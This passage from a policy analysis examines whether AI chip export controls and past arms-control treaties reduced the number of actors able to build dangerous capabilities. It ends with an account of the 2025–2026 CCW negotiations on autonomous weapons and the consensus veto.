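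Smuggling and renting can overlap. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. It is also suspected of diverting chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has since said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures could help more than extra paperwork in the United States, because a large data centre is hard to hide from its electricity supplier.

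China can also make its own AI chips. Export controls encourage this by leaving Chinese manufacturers a large market with little foreign competition. Sales in that market bring in money to improve the chips, much as a technology's early lead funds its improvement in Donald MacKenzie's histories. The controls may therefore be most effective in their first years and weaken as Chinese chips improve.

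### Training a model and running one

Chip controls do little to limit autonomous weapons, because a small targeting model needs far less computing power than a frontier model. A targeting model only has to recognise a few kinds of object in a camera image, so developers can train one on a handful of ordinary graphics cards. The trained model runs on a cheap computer like those in the Russian drones.

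Under the November rule, one Chinese company could rent up to 750 H100s without anyone needing a licence, far more than it would need for a targeting model. A limit low enough to prevent work on such a model would have to cover gaming computers and university laboratories, and no agency could check them all.

Frontier models also take much less computing power to run than to train. Training one may take thousands of chips for months, but someone with the finished parameters can run it for a few users on a single large server. Chip controls therefore limit how many actors can train a frontier model, but they do much less to limit how many can use one after somebody publishes the parameters of an equally good model.

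### How long a restriction lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap continues, a capability that only one company has in January will be available to anyone with suitable hardware by about May. Restricting access to the closed model would keep the number of users small for those four months but make little difference afterwards.

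The lag is an average, so it could be much longer for a particular skill, such as planning a cyberattack. It also depends on a few developers continuing to publish their best work. If they stopped, because of a law or because they wanted to charge for access, the lag would grow quickly. Those developers need chips too, so strict chip controls could lengthen the lag even if nobody restricted publication.

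Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He uses this to argue that no country can gain a lasting lead by scrapping its safety rules. The narrowing gap also suggests that chip controls did not preserve a large lead over that period, though the figures are now old and China might have caught up faster without the controls. Two countries' systems can also get similar test scores while one country has the chips to serve far more users.

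Falling costs make a control less effective over time, even if nobody publishes anything. Suppose it costs $100 million to train a model to a given standard, and that this cost falls by two-thirds each year. It would be about $3.7 million after three years and about $400,000 after five. A restriction that leaves five companies able to pay in the first year might leave hundreds able to pay in the fifth. A government would have to keep tightening the restriction to hold the number steady.

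Chip controls can keep the number of frontier developers small as long as the best model requires thousands of scarce chips. Barnett and Scher warn that this requirement could change.

### Which capabilities depend on a scarce input

Supply controls work best on things that builders need in large amounts, that few suppliers make, and that are hard to copy or hide. They are poorly suited to software, which is easy to copy.

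| Capability | Scarcest input | What a supply control can probably do |
|---|---|---|
| One crude autonomous drone | None | Very little |
| Large armed drones | Aircraft industry, but several countries export | Delay some buyers and send others to a different seller |
| A large fleet of small autonomous drones | Parts in bulk, mostly from China | Limit its size, if China takes part |
| Training a frontier model | Thousands of advanced chips | Keep the number of developers small for some years |
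| Running an open-weight model | Computing hardware, in much smaller amounts | Limit how many copies run, but not who has the model |

Frontier training is the clearest case of a scarce input, and the risk of concentration is already highest there. Barnett and Scher rate this trade-off for several possible futures. If the US government raced ahead and took control of AI development worldwide, they think the risk of misuse by malicious or careless actors would be low, but the risk of a lasting harmful regime would be high. If governments left AI companies mostly alone, as they do now, they think misuse would be the greater risk of the two. These ratings are judgements by people who prefer a third option, an international halt, but the ratings match what happens when a rule removes able actors and leaves the strongest one in place.

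A chip control helps more if it stops a reckless developer than if it only stops the rivals of an American company that is just as likely to make a mistake. Export licences and end-use checks don't apply to what that company builds in the United States.

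## Have past weapons treaties reduced the number of builders?

A weapons treaty can bind all its parties, including the state with the best factories, whereas a government that restricts exports can still build what it denies to others. A treaty can therefore, in principle, reduce unilateral risk without leaving one state in charge. It is hard to tell how often treaties have done this, because states choose whether to join, and a state that would have gone without the weapon anyway gives up nothing by joining a ban.

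### Separating a treaty's effect from its membership

Suppose that 80 out of 100 states have no interest in a weapon and the other 20 each have a 50% chance of building it. All 80 uninterested states and ten of the interested ones join a ban, which doesn't change any state's chance of building the weapon. About five of the 90 members will build it (6%), compared with about five of the ten states outside the ban (50%). The members' rate is about one-ninth of the non-members' rate only because the uninterested states all joined.

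The treaty's apparent effect disappears if we compare only the interested states, because about five of the ten inside the treaty build the weapon, as do about five of the ten outside. A good study therefore has to compare members with non-members that wanted the weapon about as much. This is difficult because governments rarely admit to wanting a forbidden weapon.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes two ideal but impossible experiments, replaying history without the treaty and assigning membership at random. It also points out that joining a treaty doesn't prove a lack of interest in the weapon. A government that wants the weapon may join because its allies insist, then find that inspectors get in the way. Or a government with no such ambitions may join, and its successors may later want the weapon but fear that leaving would reveal their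 plans. The treaty restrains the state in both cases, but in a dataset these states look the same as one that never wanted the weapon.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today. Miller (2024) writes in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* that a new nuclear power has appeared about once every seven years on average, and that many states have abandoned their nuclear weapons programmes.

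The gap between Kennedy's numbers and today's is weak evidence that any particular treaty worked. He was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, and he wanted support for a ban on nuclear tests. Miller notes that policymakers and analysts have often predicted a sudden wave of new nuclear powers, and that none has come. If forecasters regularly exaggerate, the number of nuclear powers would have fallen short of their forecasts even without a treaty.

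The main treaty is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that more than 190 countries have signed, that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

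This record is less impressive than it sounds, because much of it could be explained just by which countries chose to join and stay. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left in 2003, three years before its first test. South Africa built six bombs while outside the treaty. Its decision to give them up led it to join in 1991, after it had dismantled them.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They treated each country in each year as a separate observation and used several variables to estimate how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty. They then paired members with non-members that had very similar estimated likelihoods, and compared how often the two groups pursued or obtained nuclear weapons. If the model accounts for how much each government wanted them, the remaining difference is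 the treaty's effect.

In simulations of states at risk of seeking the bomb, a state outside the treaty had a 6.65% chance each year of pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 1.14% for a member. These figures would be far too high for most countries. If the yearly chances stayed the same for 20 years, about 75% of such states would pursue the bomb outside the treaty and about 20% inside it. With ten such states deciding independently, the chance that at least one pursues the bomb in a given year would be about 50% if all were outside the treaty and 11% if all were members.

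Earlier research is less clear. Fuhrmann and Lupu listed 13 statistical studies. Six associated the treaty with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. One reason the findings differ is that few countries have ever built the bomb. CSIS warns that reclassifying a handful of events can change a study's conclusion, and that historians often disagree about when a secret programme began.

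Matching also can't correct for unmeasured differences between countries. If governments with no nuclear ambitions were more likely to join for reasons missing from the model, their lack of interest would be mistaken for an effect of the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how strong such a hidden influence would need to be to reverse their result, and found that it would have to be large. A smaller one could still shrink the effect considerably, so their evidence is more reliable on the direction of the effect than on its size.

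#### Alliances and pressure

Some historians and political scientists give more credit to the United States than to the treaty, because it promised to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own bombs. Those promises may not have been enough. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, a study of West Germany's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969, Gerzhoy argues that the United States also had to threaten to abandon the country militarily. Miller similarly credits a combination of coercion and reassurance for the restraint of American allies.

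The United States often pressed the same government both to give up its programme and to join the treaty, which is a serious problem for the statistical estimate. A study that measures membership better than it measures private threats will attribute some of the threats' effect to the treaty. Taiwan's case helps to separate the two effects, because Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 but continued secret nuclear work until 1988, when the United States forced it to close the main facilities.

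The treaty and the pressure probably also helped each other. Inspections can alert other governments to a programme, and a broken promise gives them a reason to impose sanctions that third countries will accept. But together they sometimes fail or take a long time to work. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Libya ran a secret weapons programme for decades before dismantling it in 2003 under intense pressure, and Iran continued covert uranium enrichment for years despite diplomacy and military strikes. Sandberg adds that difficult engineering also helped because it made controls on materials and key components workable. Suppliers of small drones have no comparable advantage.

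Unlike most bans, the NPT does not treat its parties alike. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but all still have sizable arsenals. The treaty has probably reduced unilateral risk while preserving a few states' privileged position. If Miller is right about the importance of American pressure, the number of nuclear powers also depends partly on what one government is willing and able to enforce. He worries that American sanctions are becoming less effective, and that rivalry between the great powers may lead them to overlook a new nuclear programme in a country they need.

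### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Each party must declare its stocks and factories. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations, watch the destruction of the stocks and visit civilian chemical plants. By July 2023, the eight parties that had declared stocks had destroyed all of them, about 72,000 tonnes.

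The Chemical Weapons Convention is the clearest case of a treaty removing weapons that already existed. Inspectors could measure what went into the incinerators instead of estimating what states wanted. But selection still makes the treaty's effect look larger than it was, because some states that joined had other reasons to give up these weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the largest stocks, had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of theirs. Chemical weapons are also of limited use against soldiers with masks and protective suits, so well-equipped armies had less reason to keep them.

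Syria is a harder test because its government clearly wanted chemical weapons. In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Weeks later, under the threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries removed and destroyed them under international supervision. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW later found that the Syrian government had used sarin again in April 2017, at Khan Shaykhun. The OPCW also held the Syrian air force responsible for a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018.

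So the government had either hidden some sarin or its ingredients, or made more. Inspectors could confirm that Syria destroyed what it declared, but they couldn't do the same for what it left out. Chlorine was even harder to control, because cities need it to purify water and removing it all would have been unreasonable. The convention probably left Syria with a much smaller arsenal, but the government was still able and willing to make chemical weapons.

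The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969, so the treaty didn't cause that decision. The Soviet Union signed in 1972 and then greatly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

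In 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak but could not send inspectors. They learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when senior scientists defected around the end of the Cold War. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

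For almost 20 years, one superpower kept the ban while the other secretly broke it. A ban without inspections can increase concentration risk in this way, because honest parties disarm and the cheat then has a capability that few or none of its rivals have. If more than one party cheated, the capability would be less concentrated, but honest parties would still be at a disadvantage.

The difference between the two conventions may reflect the weapons as well as inspection. A chemical arsenal consists of many tonnes of material in shells and tanks, while a biological programme can start with a few vials and grow what it needs in equipment that also makes vaccines. Inspectors would therefore have had a harder job in Soviet laboratories than at a chemical weapons incinerator in Utah. Sandberg thinks the strong taboo against biological weapons has helped keep them from spreading, although he expects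 the risk to grow. If he is right, the biological convention may have restrained some smaller states, but there is no good estimate of how many.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

Antipersonnel landmines explode when a person steps on or touches them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits parties from making, storing, transferring or using these mines, and requires them to destroy their stocks. More than 50 states have produced antipersonnel mines at some time, but Landmine Monitor (2025), which the International Campaign to Ban Landmines publishes, lists only 12 producers. Only four of these, India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea, appeared to be actively making or developing mines. The other eight had not ruled out future production.

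Under the treaty, 94 parties have also finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, according to Landmine Monitor. But the number of producers had started to fall before negotiations began, and the United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, which all have large armies, never joined.

Finland is better evidence that the treaty restrained a state that wanted mines. It has a border of more than 1,300 km with Russia, and its army valued mines enough to keep more than a million. Finland joined the treaty only in 2012 and then destroyed them.

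#### The withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland left early in 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, these were the most withdrawals ever from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments said they were responding to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes their reason as the "security situation in our region". Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine.

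Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reported that the number of states outside the treaty that produce antipersonnel mines or keep the option to do so had risen to 15. Five of them were actively producing mines. The number of parties to the treaty had fallen from 166 to 162, because five states left and Lebanon joined.

The new production could be large. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Polish officials have raised the possibility of exporting some to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's planned purchase is more than a quarter of the number of mines that 94 states destroyed under the treaty. Polish production could begin by the end of 2026, according to the campaign's latest report, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat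 in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Finland plans to start making one million mines in 2028.

These plans give a rough idea of how long a treaty's effect can last after a state leaves. Finland will have gone about two years without new mines of its own by the time production starts, because it destroyed its old ones. The delay may reflect budgets as well as lost stocks and factories, so the treaty may not account for all of it. Two years is still a substantial delay for a weapon as simple as a landmine, and a war might be decided in that time.

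Ukraine cannot leave in the same way. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but if the departing state is at war at that point, it remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which Landmine Monitor says is unlawful. The campaign's 2026 report found that Ukraine was using and producing mines, including 3D-printed mines and mines dropped by drones. The treaty's ban did little to limit a state that could build the weapon and thought its survival depended on it.

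Armed groups are outside the treaty. Landmine Monitor found that in the year or so to October 2025, such groups used antipersonnel mines in ten countries that had joined the ban, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria. Improvised mines that explode on contact caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other type of mine or leftover explosive. Many groups can make them from fertiliser and household parts. Counting only the states that produce mines therefore exaggerates how much the ban reduced the number of actors able to make them.

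#### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area, and some explode only later, when a civilian finds them. A convention agreed in 2008 bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of these weapons. About 35 states have developed or made them, and roughly half have stopped. Parties finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023. As with mines, several of the largest military powers never joined, including the United States, Russia and China.

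In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the ban on cluster munitions. Its government argued that it should not rule out an effective weapon that Russia, its potential enemy, was using in Ukraine. No other party had left by the end of that year. ICBL-CMC, the campaign against mines and cluster munitions, has since described the ban as holding firm, although Thailand, which is not a party, has admitted using the weapons.

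The withdrawals from both treaties fit a simple explanation. Governments joined when a major war in Europe seemed unlikely, so they gave up little. When the threat grew, the weapons became more valuable and the states nearest to Russia left. The treaties still appear to have had some effect, since most parties stayed and the departing states spent years without the weapons. But a treaty is most likely to fail among the states that most want the weapon, especially when the threat of war is high. In terms of the unilateralist's curse, it mainly lowers the chance that less eager actors go ahead, which reduces the total risk only modestly.

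### Bans made before the weapon was in use

The bans on mines and chemical weapons came after millions of people had seen what these weapons do. Autonomous weapons are at an earlier stage of use, so two bans on weapons that armies had barely used may be better comparisons.

In 1995, parties to the CCW adopted a protocol on laser weapons meant to blind people permanently. The ICRC, which had campaigned for it, said this was the first time since 1868 that a weapon of military interest had been banned before its use in battle. In a statement quoted by Sandberg, the ICRC said the weapon's "production and proliferation" had "appeared imminent".

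There is some evidence that the protocol on blinding laser weapons reduced the number of builders. The US Army was developing a laser that soldiers could mount on a rifle, and cancelled it in 1995. A Chinese company was offering foreign buyers the ZM-87, a portable laser that could injure eyes from two or three kilometres away, and reportedly stopped making it around 2000. The protocol therefore covered a kind of weapon that at least two states had wanted enough to spend money on.

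However, both states gave up rather little. Fog, smoke and protective goggles all weaken a laser, and a soldier who can aim one at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot the enemy instead. Armies also kept lasers that temporarily dazzle people or blind cameras, which Sandberg thinks may partly circumvent the ban. The protocol prohibits use and transfer but not production. This was apparently enough to stop states from building blinding lasers, probably because a weapon of such modest value was not worth the cost and the disgrace if they could neither use nor sell it.

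The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) bans hostile changes to the environment that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. From 1967 to 1972, the US Air Force seeded clouds over Southeast Asia, hoping that extra rain would wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. It isn't clear how much extra rain fell, and the United States ended the operation five years before the convention. Sandberg notes that nobody has a militarily useful way to control the weather even now.

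This convention has almost certainly changed very little so far, because its parties give up a weapon that does not work and may continue civilian cloud seeding. It might matter more if someone learned to control the weather reliably, but states could then withdraw, citing changed circumstances, as Poland and Finland did when they left the landmine treaty.

Banning a weapon before it enters service can still reduce opposition to giving it up, though this benefit is hard to measure. No regiment has trained with the weapon yet, and no factory's workers depend on it for their jobs. But both early bans covered weapons of doubtful value, so they are poor evidence that an early ban would restrain weapons technology that armies find very useful, such as the AI guidance that Russian and Ukrainian forces use in drones.

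### Why verification is hard

States could agree to more bans if they could check that others were complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that checking is the main obstacle to agreement, because the transparency each side needs to detect cheating may also help a rival plan an attack or copy a design.

According to this argument, a state can accept a verified agreement only if inspectors can detect cheating in time with no more access than the state can allow without endangering its own security. If they need more access than that, there is no deal, even if both sides would prefer to save the money they spend on weapons.

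In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union limited the number of launchers for their long-range missiles, partly because satellites could count the silos from space. Neither had to admit inspectors to its secret sites, so *a* was low. Iraq, by contrast, had to prove after the 1991 Gulf War that it had no forbidden weapons, but the inspections that could have proved this also exposed its defences and its leaders' movements to the United States, which might attack. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off among the great powers between the world wars and in the Cold War. Together with Iraq, these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. The cases support the theory well, but a government that simply wants to keep its weapons also has reason to call inspections dangerous.

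In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) extended this work to technology with civilian uses. They argue that how hard such technology is to control depends on how easily an inspector can distinguish military from civilian uses, and on how deeply the technology is *integrated* into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Having both uses does not by itself make a technology hard to control. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to examine more to detect cheating, which raises *a*. If the technology is highly integrated, inspectors will see many military and commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement, which lowers *s*. They compared modern weapons technologies on both measures and concluded that agreements are hardest to reach when the uses are hard to tell apart and integration is high.

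Uranium enrichment is among the easier activities to inspect. A plant can make either reactor fuel or bomb material, but inspectors can take samples and measure how far the operators have enriched the uranium. Few other industries need such a plant, so a visit reveals little unrelated information. Civilian biology is harder to inspect because many hospitals, universities and drug companies use the same equipment as a weapons programme, and companies fear that inspections would expose trade secrets.

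Small autonomous drones are close to the worst case for inspection. The hardware can look the same whether or not a person chooses the target, so an inspector would have to read the software, and reread it after each update. But the software also reveals what the drone recognises, and therefore how to fool it, so few armies would show it to a rival during a war. People in Zaporizhzhia already hang plastic sheets to confuse Russian drones, and someone who had read the code would know much better what works.

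Inspectors could look for physical signs instead, such as a lack of equipment for a human operator, which helped Ukrainian specialists identify the V2U drone as autonomous. This would catch only careless builders, because others could install a radio they never intended to use. A ban on large autonomous systems, such as crewless warships, would be easier to check, though inspectors would still have to establish whether a person or software chooses the targets.

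Frontier AI is partly checkable, because inspectors could find the large data centres that training requires. It is harder to tell whether the chips there are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Developers would resist inspection of the training itself, because inspectors might learn how to copy it. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper written with AI assistance, claims that verification is impossible for AI and that barriers to entry are low. Both claims fit small drones better than frontier training, which still needs thousands of scarce chips.

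### How the treaties compare

The evidence is best for bans on weapons that inspectors can see, weigh or sample, but autonomous drones are more like landmines and biological weapons. Like landmines, they are cheap and attractive to a country that fears invasion, and armed groups may be able to make them. They also depend on technology that civilians use every day, as biological weapons do. The ratings in the table are judgements, and "builders" means states unless the table mentions other groups.

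| Treaty | Effect on the number of builders | Strength of the evidence | Likeness to autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Probably kept it lower, along with alliances and American pressure | Moderate | Low, because a bomb needs rare material and large plants |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Eight states destroyed their declared stocks, but Syria kept or rebuilt some capability | Strong for declared stocks, weak for hidden ones | Moderate, because civilian industry can make the weapons but inspectors can test for chemicals |
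| Biological Weapons Convention | Did not stop the Soviet Union, but may have discouraged smaller states | Weak | High, because sites can be small and civilian work looks similar |
| Mine Ban Treaty | More than 50 past producers, then 12 in 2025 and 15 in 2026, including states that only keep the option; little effect on armed groups | Moderate | High for cheap drones, low for complex systems |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | About half of roughly 35 past producers stopped | Moderate to weak | Moderate, because major armies want the weapons but can count them |
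| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | Probably helped to end a few programmes | Weak to moderate | Moderate, because it was an early ban under the CCW but demand was low |
| Environmental Modification Convention | Almost certainly none so far | Moderate, because no useful weapon exists | Low |

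## What has the effort to regulate autonomous weapons by treaty achieved?

The parties to the CCW agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995 and put autonomous weapons on their agenda in 2013. Since then they have agreed on what an autonomous weapon is and on some general principles for using one, but they have adopted no binding rules on these weapons. In November 2026 they gave themselves until 2028 to write an "instrument", which may not be a treaty.

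### From informal meetings to a draft

The parties held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Every party can take part, so the group is in effect the same governments, with more lawyers and engineers also attending. In 2019 it produced 11 guiding principles. In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group spent 30 days over three years in formal meetings on this task. It worked from a draft that its chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

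Support for a treaty grew quickly late in the talks. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). Varella's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (2026) put the number at more than 70 by the end of the March 2026 session. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW. Those 70 make up 55% of the parties, enough to win a simple majority vote if the CCW held votes.

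Meanwhile, a few governments were trying to weaken the draft. In March the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft final report from July and a revised one from 3 September, the day before the last session was due to end. Austria's delegate later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. American and Russian opposition still put agreement in doubt on the final day (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Both countries accepted the text in the early hours of 5 September, but it is officially dated 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock.

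### What the September report contains

The report follows what diplomats call a *two-tier approach*, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Its main reference point is international humanitarian law, which governs how people fight wars and forbids attacks on civilians. The table compares what the group kept with what it dropped, based on Human Rights Watch's account and the United Nations transcript of what delegates said at the September preparatory meeting.

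| Subject | Kept in the adopted report | Dropped from earlier drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Standards that apply | International humanitarian law | Other international law, ethical considerations |
| Prohibitions | Limits on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | An explicit ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit |
| Human role | Control and human judgement, with some measures to preserve them | Human authorisation of major changes to the mission or the targets |
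| Technical quality | A requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects | Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability |
| Legal review | Reviews of weapons | New reviews after someone modifies a weapon |
| Stage | Measures to reduce risk during a weapon's life cycle | References to design and development |

The prohibitions add little to existing law, because humanitarian law already forbids states to use a weapon that cannot comply with it. Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that "must" in the text refers only to obligations states already have. The ICRC welcomed the principle that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, but regretted that the group had mostly restated general rules and given developers and soldiers little specific guidance.

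The most important provisions dropped from the July draft were probably two that restricted unpredictable weapons. One, which a working paper by the ICRC (2026) had praised, prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited. The other required the weapon to be predictable and reliable. Together they would have given engineers requirements to test weapons against.

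The rules on human control can also be interpreted broadly. Italy's delegate described control as something people exercise "directly or indirectly". Türkiye understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised in advance, without requiring constant human control. On a generous reading, an officer who approves a type of target, an area and a time limit has exercised control even if nobody watches the attack. Norway's delegate said states still have to work out the limits of acceptable autonomy.

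None of the elements that delegates described restricts who may develop or possess an autonomous weapon. An earlier draft seems to have restricted developing or acquiring prohibited weapons, since it included an exception that let states do so for training and countermeasures. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants called this exception a loophole. The chair replied that he had taken the wording from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but a participant pointed out that he had left out that convention's reporting requirements.

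Türkiye also insisted that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. If a future treaty accepted this condition, inspectors could not demand to read a drone's software, which is the most direct way to check whether the drone chooses its own targets.

The elements aren't binding in any case. The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus what to do next. The states that weakened the text in September would therefore have the same power in November.

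### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control, the Los Angeles Times reported. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. Israel was also willing to keep talking within the CCW, but stressed that the September report did not settle what kind of instrument would follow.

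The conference opened on Monday 16 November under Julien Thöni of Switzerland and stopped before noon. Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union and civil society groups join the debate, so the parties could not adopt an agenda and held most of the week's talks in private. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

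*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of those talks. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgement of the result is predictable, but his record of how the proposals changed is useful.

| Time | Task proposed for the expert group |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
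| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a protocol or one or more "instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly specifies and codifies existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol, then without one |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
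| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority had supported the first version, and a dozen states had wanted to finish within a year. Russia reportedly rejected the word "negotiate" to the end. Its head of delegation is said to have told others that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, the outcome was decided by someone who was not at the talks.

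Anews reported that the expert group now has two years to write the instrument and recommend what legal form it should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

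Both descriptions are fair. The group previously had only to collect elements for an instrument, and now it has to write one, which is progress. Diplomats told to "elaborate" an instrument can draft a treaty just as well as diplomats told to "negotiate" one. But the commitment to aim for binding rules is gone, and its supporters will have to persuade the same governments that refused it in November to accept it.

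### One state's veto

Under the consensus rule, one refusal is enough to prevent a rule, just as one workshop's decision is enough to create a weapon.

Suppose we could measure the strength of a rule on a scale from 0 to 10, and that state *i* will accept any rule up to strength *sᵢ*. The strongest rule that *n* states can adopt by consensus is then

S = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).

If 127 states would accept a rule of strength 7 and one would accept only a rule of strength 1, the agreed rule has strength 1. This model is crude, since states can trade concessions on other subjects, but it fits what happened on Friday night in Geneva well. Each new draft left out something most delegations wanted, in an attempt to win over the one or two that had not yet agreed.

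A single state that is less willing to agree than all the others can therefore decide for all the parties. Its power is narrower than the power to decide for everyone that a weapon will be built, because it can only keep things as they are. For autonomous weapons, however, one veto in Geneva leaves every capable actor, dozens in all, free to decide whether to build them. These include governments that would have accepted a ban if their rivals had.

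It is hard to tell how many states want to block a treaty. One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. A government that dislikes a proposal can avoid some embarrassment by staying quiet if it expects another to object first. If Russia stopped objecting, another state might have to object openly.

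Consensus also has an advantage. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW, and the states that accepted the September report included those best able to build these weapons. South Korea's delegate argued that work without all the major states would be less practical and effective. A majority could have written a much stronger text in September, but Russia and the United States would probably have ignored it.

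### The case for binding rules now, and the case against

Supporters of a treaty argue that armies are already beginning to use these weapons and that the chance to limit them will not last. Pope Leo XIV and humanitarian groups have urged governments to act before the weapons become too common to regulate easily. Austria wants to avoid a "myriad" of national interpretations of what the law allows. The ICRC emphasises that these weapons can be unpredictable, unlike a bullet fired from a gun.

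Russia and the United States reply that existing law is enough. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and it places duties on states and people, who remain responsible when they use a machine. Russia's delegate said that governments should choose their own methods of human control. The US delegate, however, agreed that states need to clarify how the law applies and when they should review modified weapons, and suggested voluntary exchanges about national practice and expert subgroups on legal and technical questions.

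The argument from existing law is fairly strong for individual attacks. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded market is probably already breaking the law, and a new treaty would mainly make the violation easier to prove. But humanitarian law does much less to limit how many states or companies can build such a weapon. A government could obey it fully and still become another builder, or sell the weapon to a less careful government.

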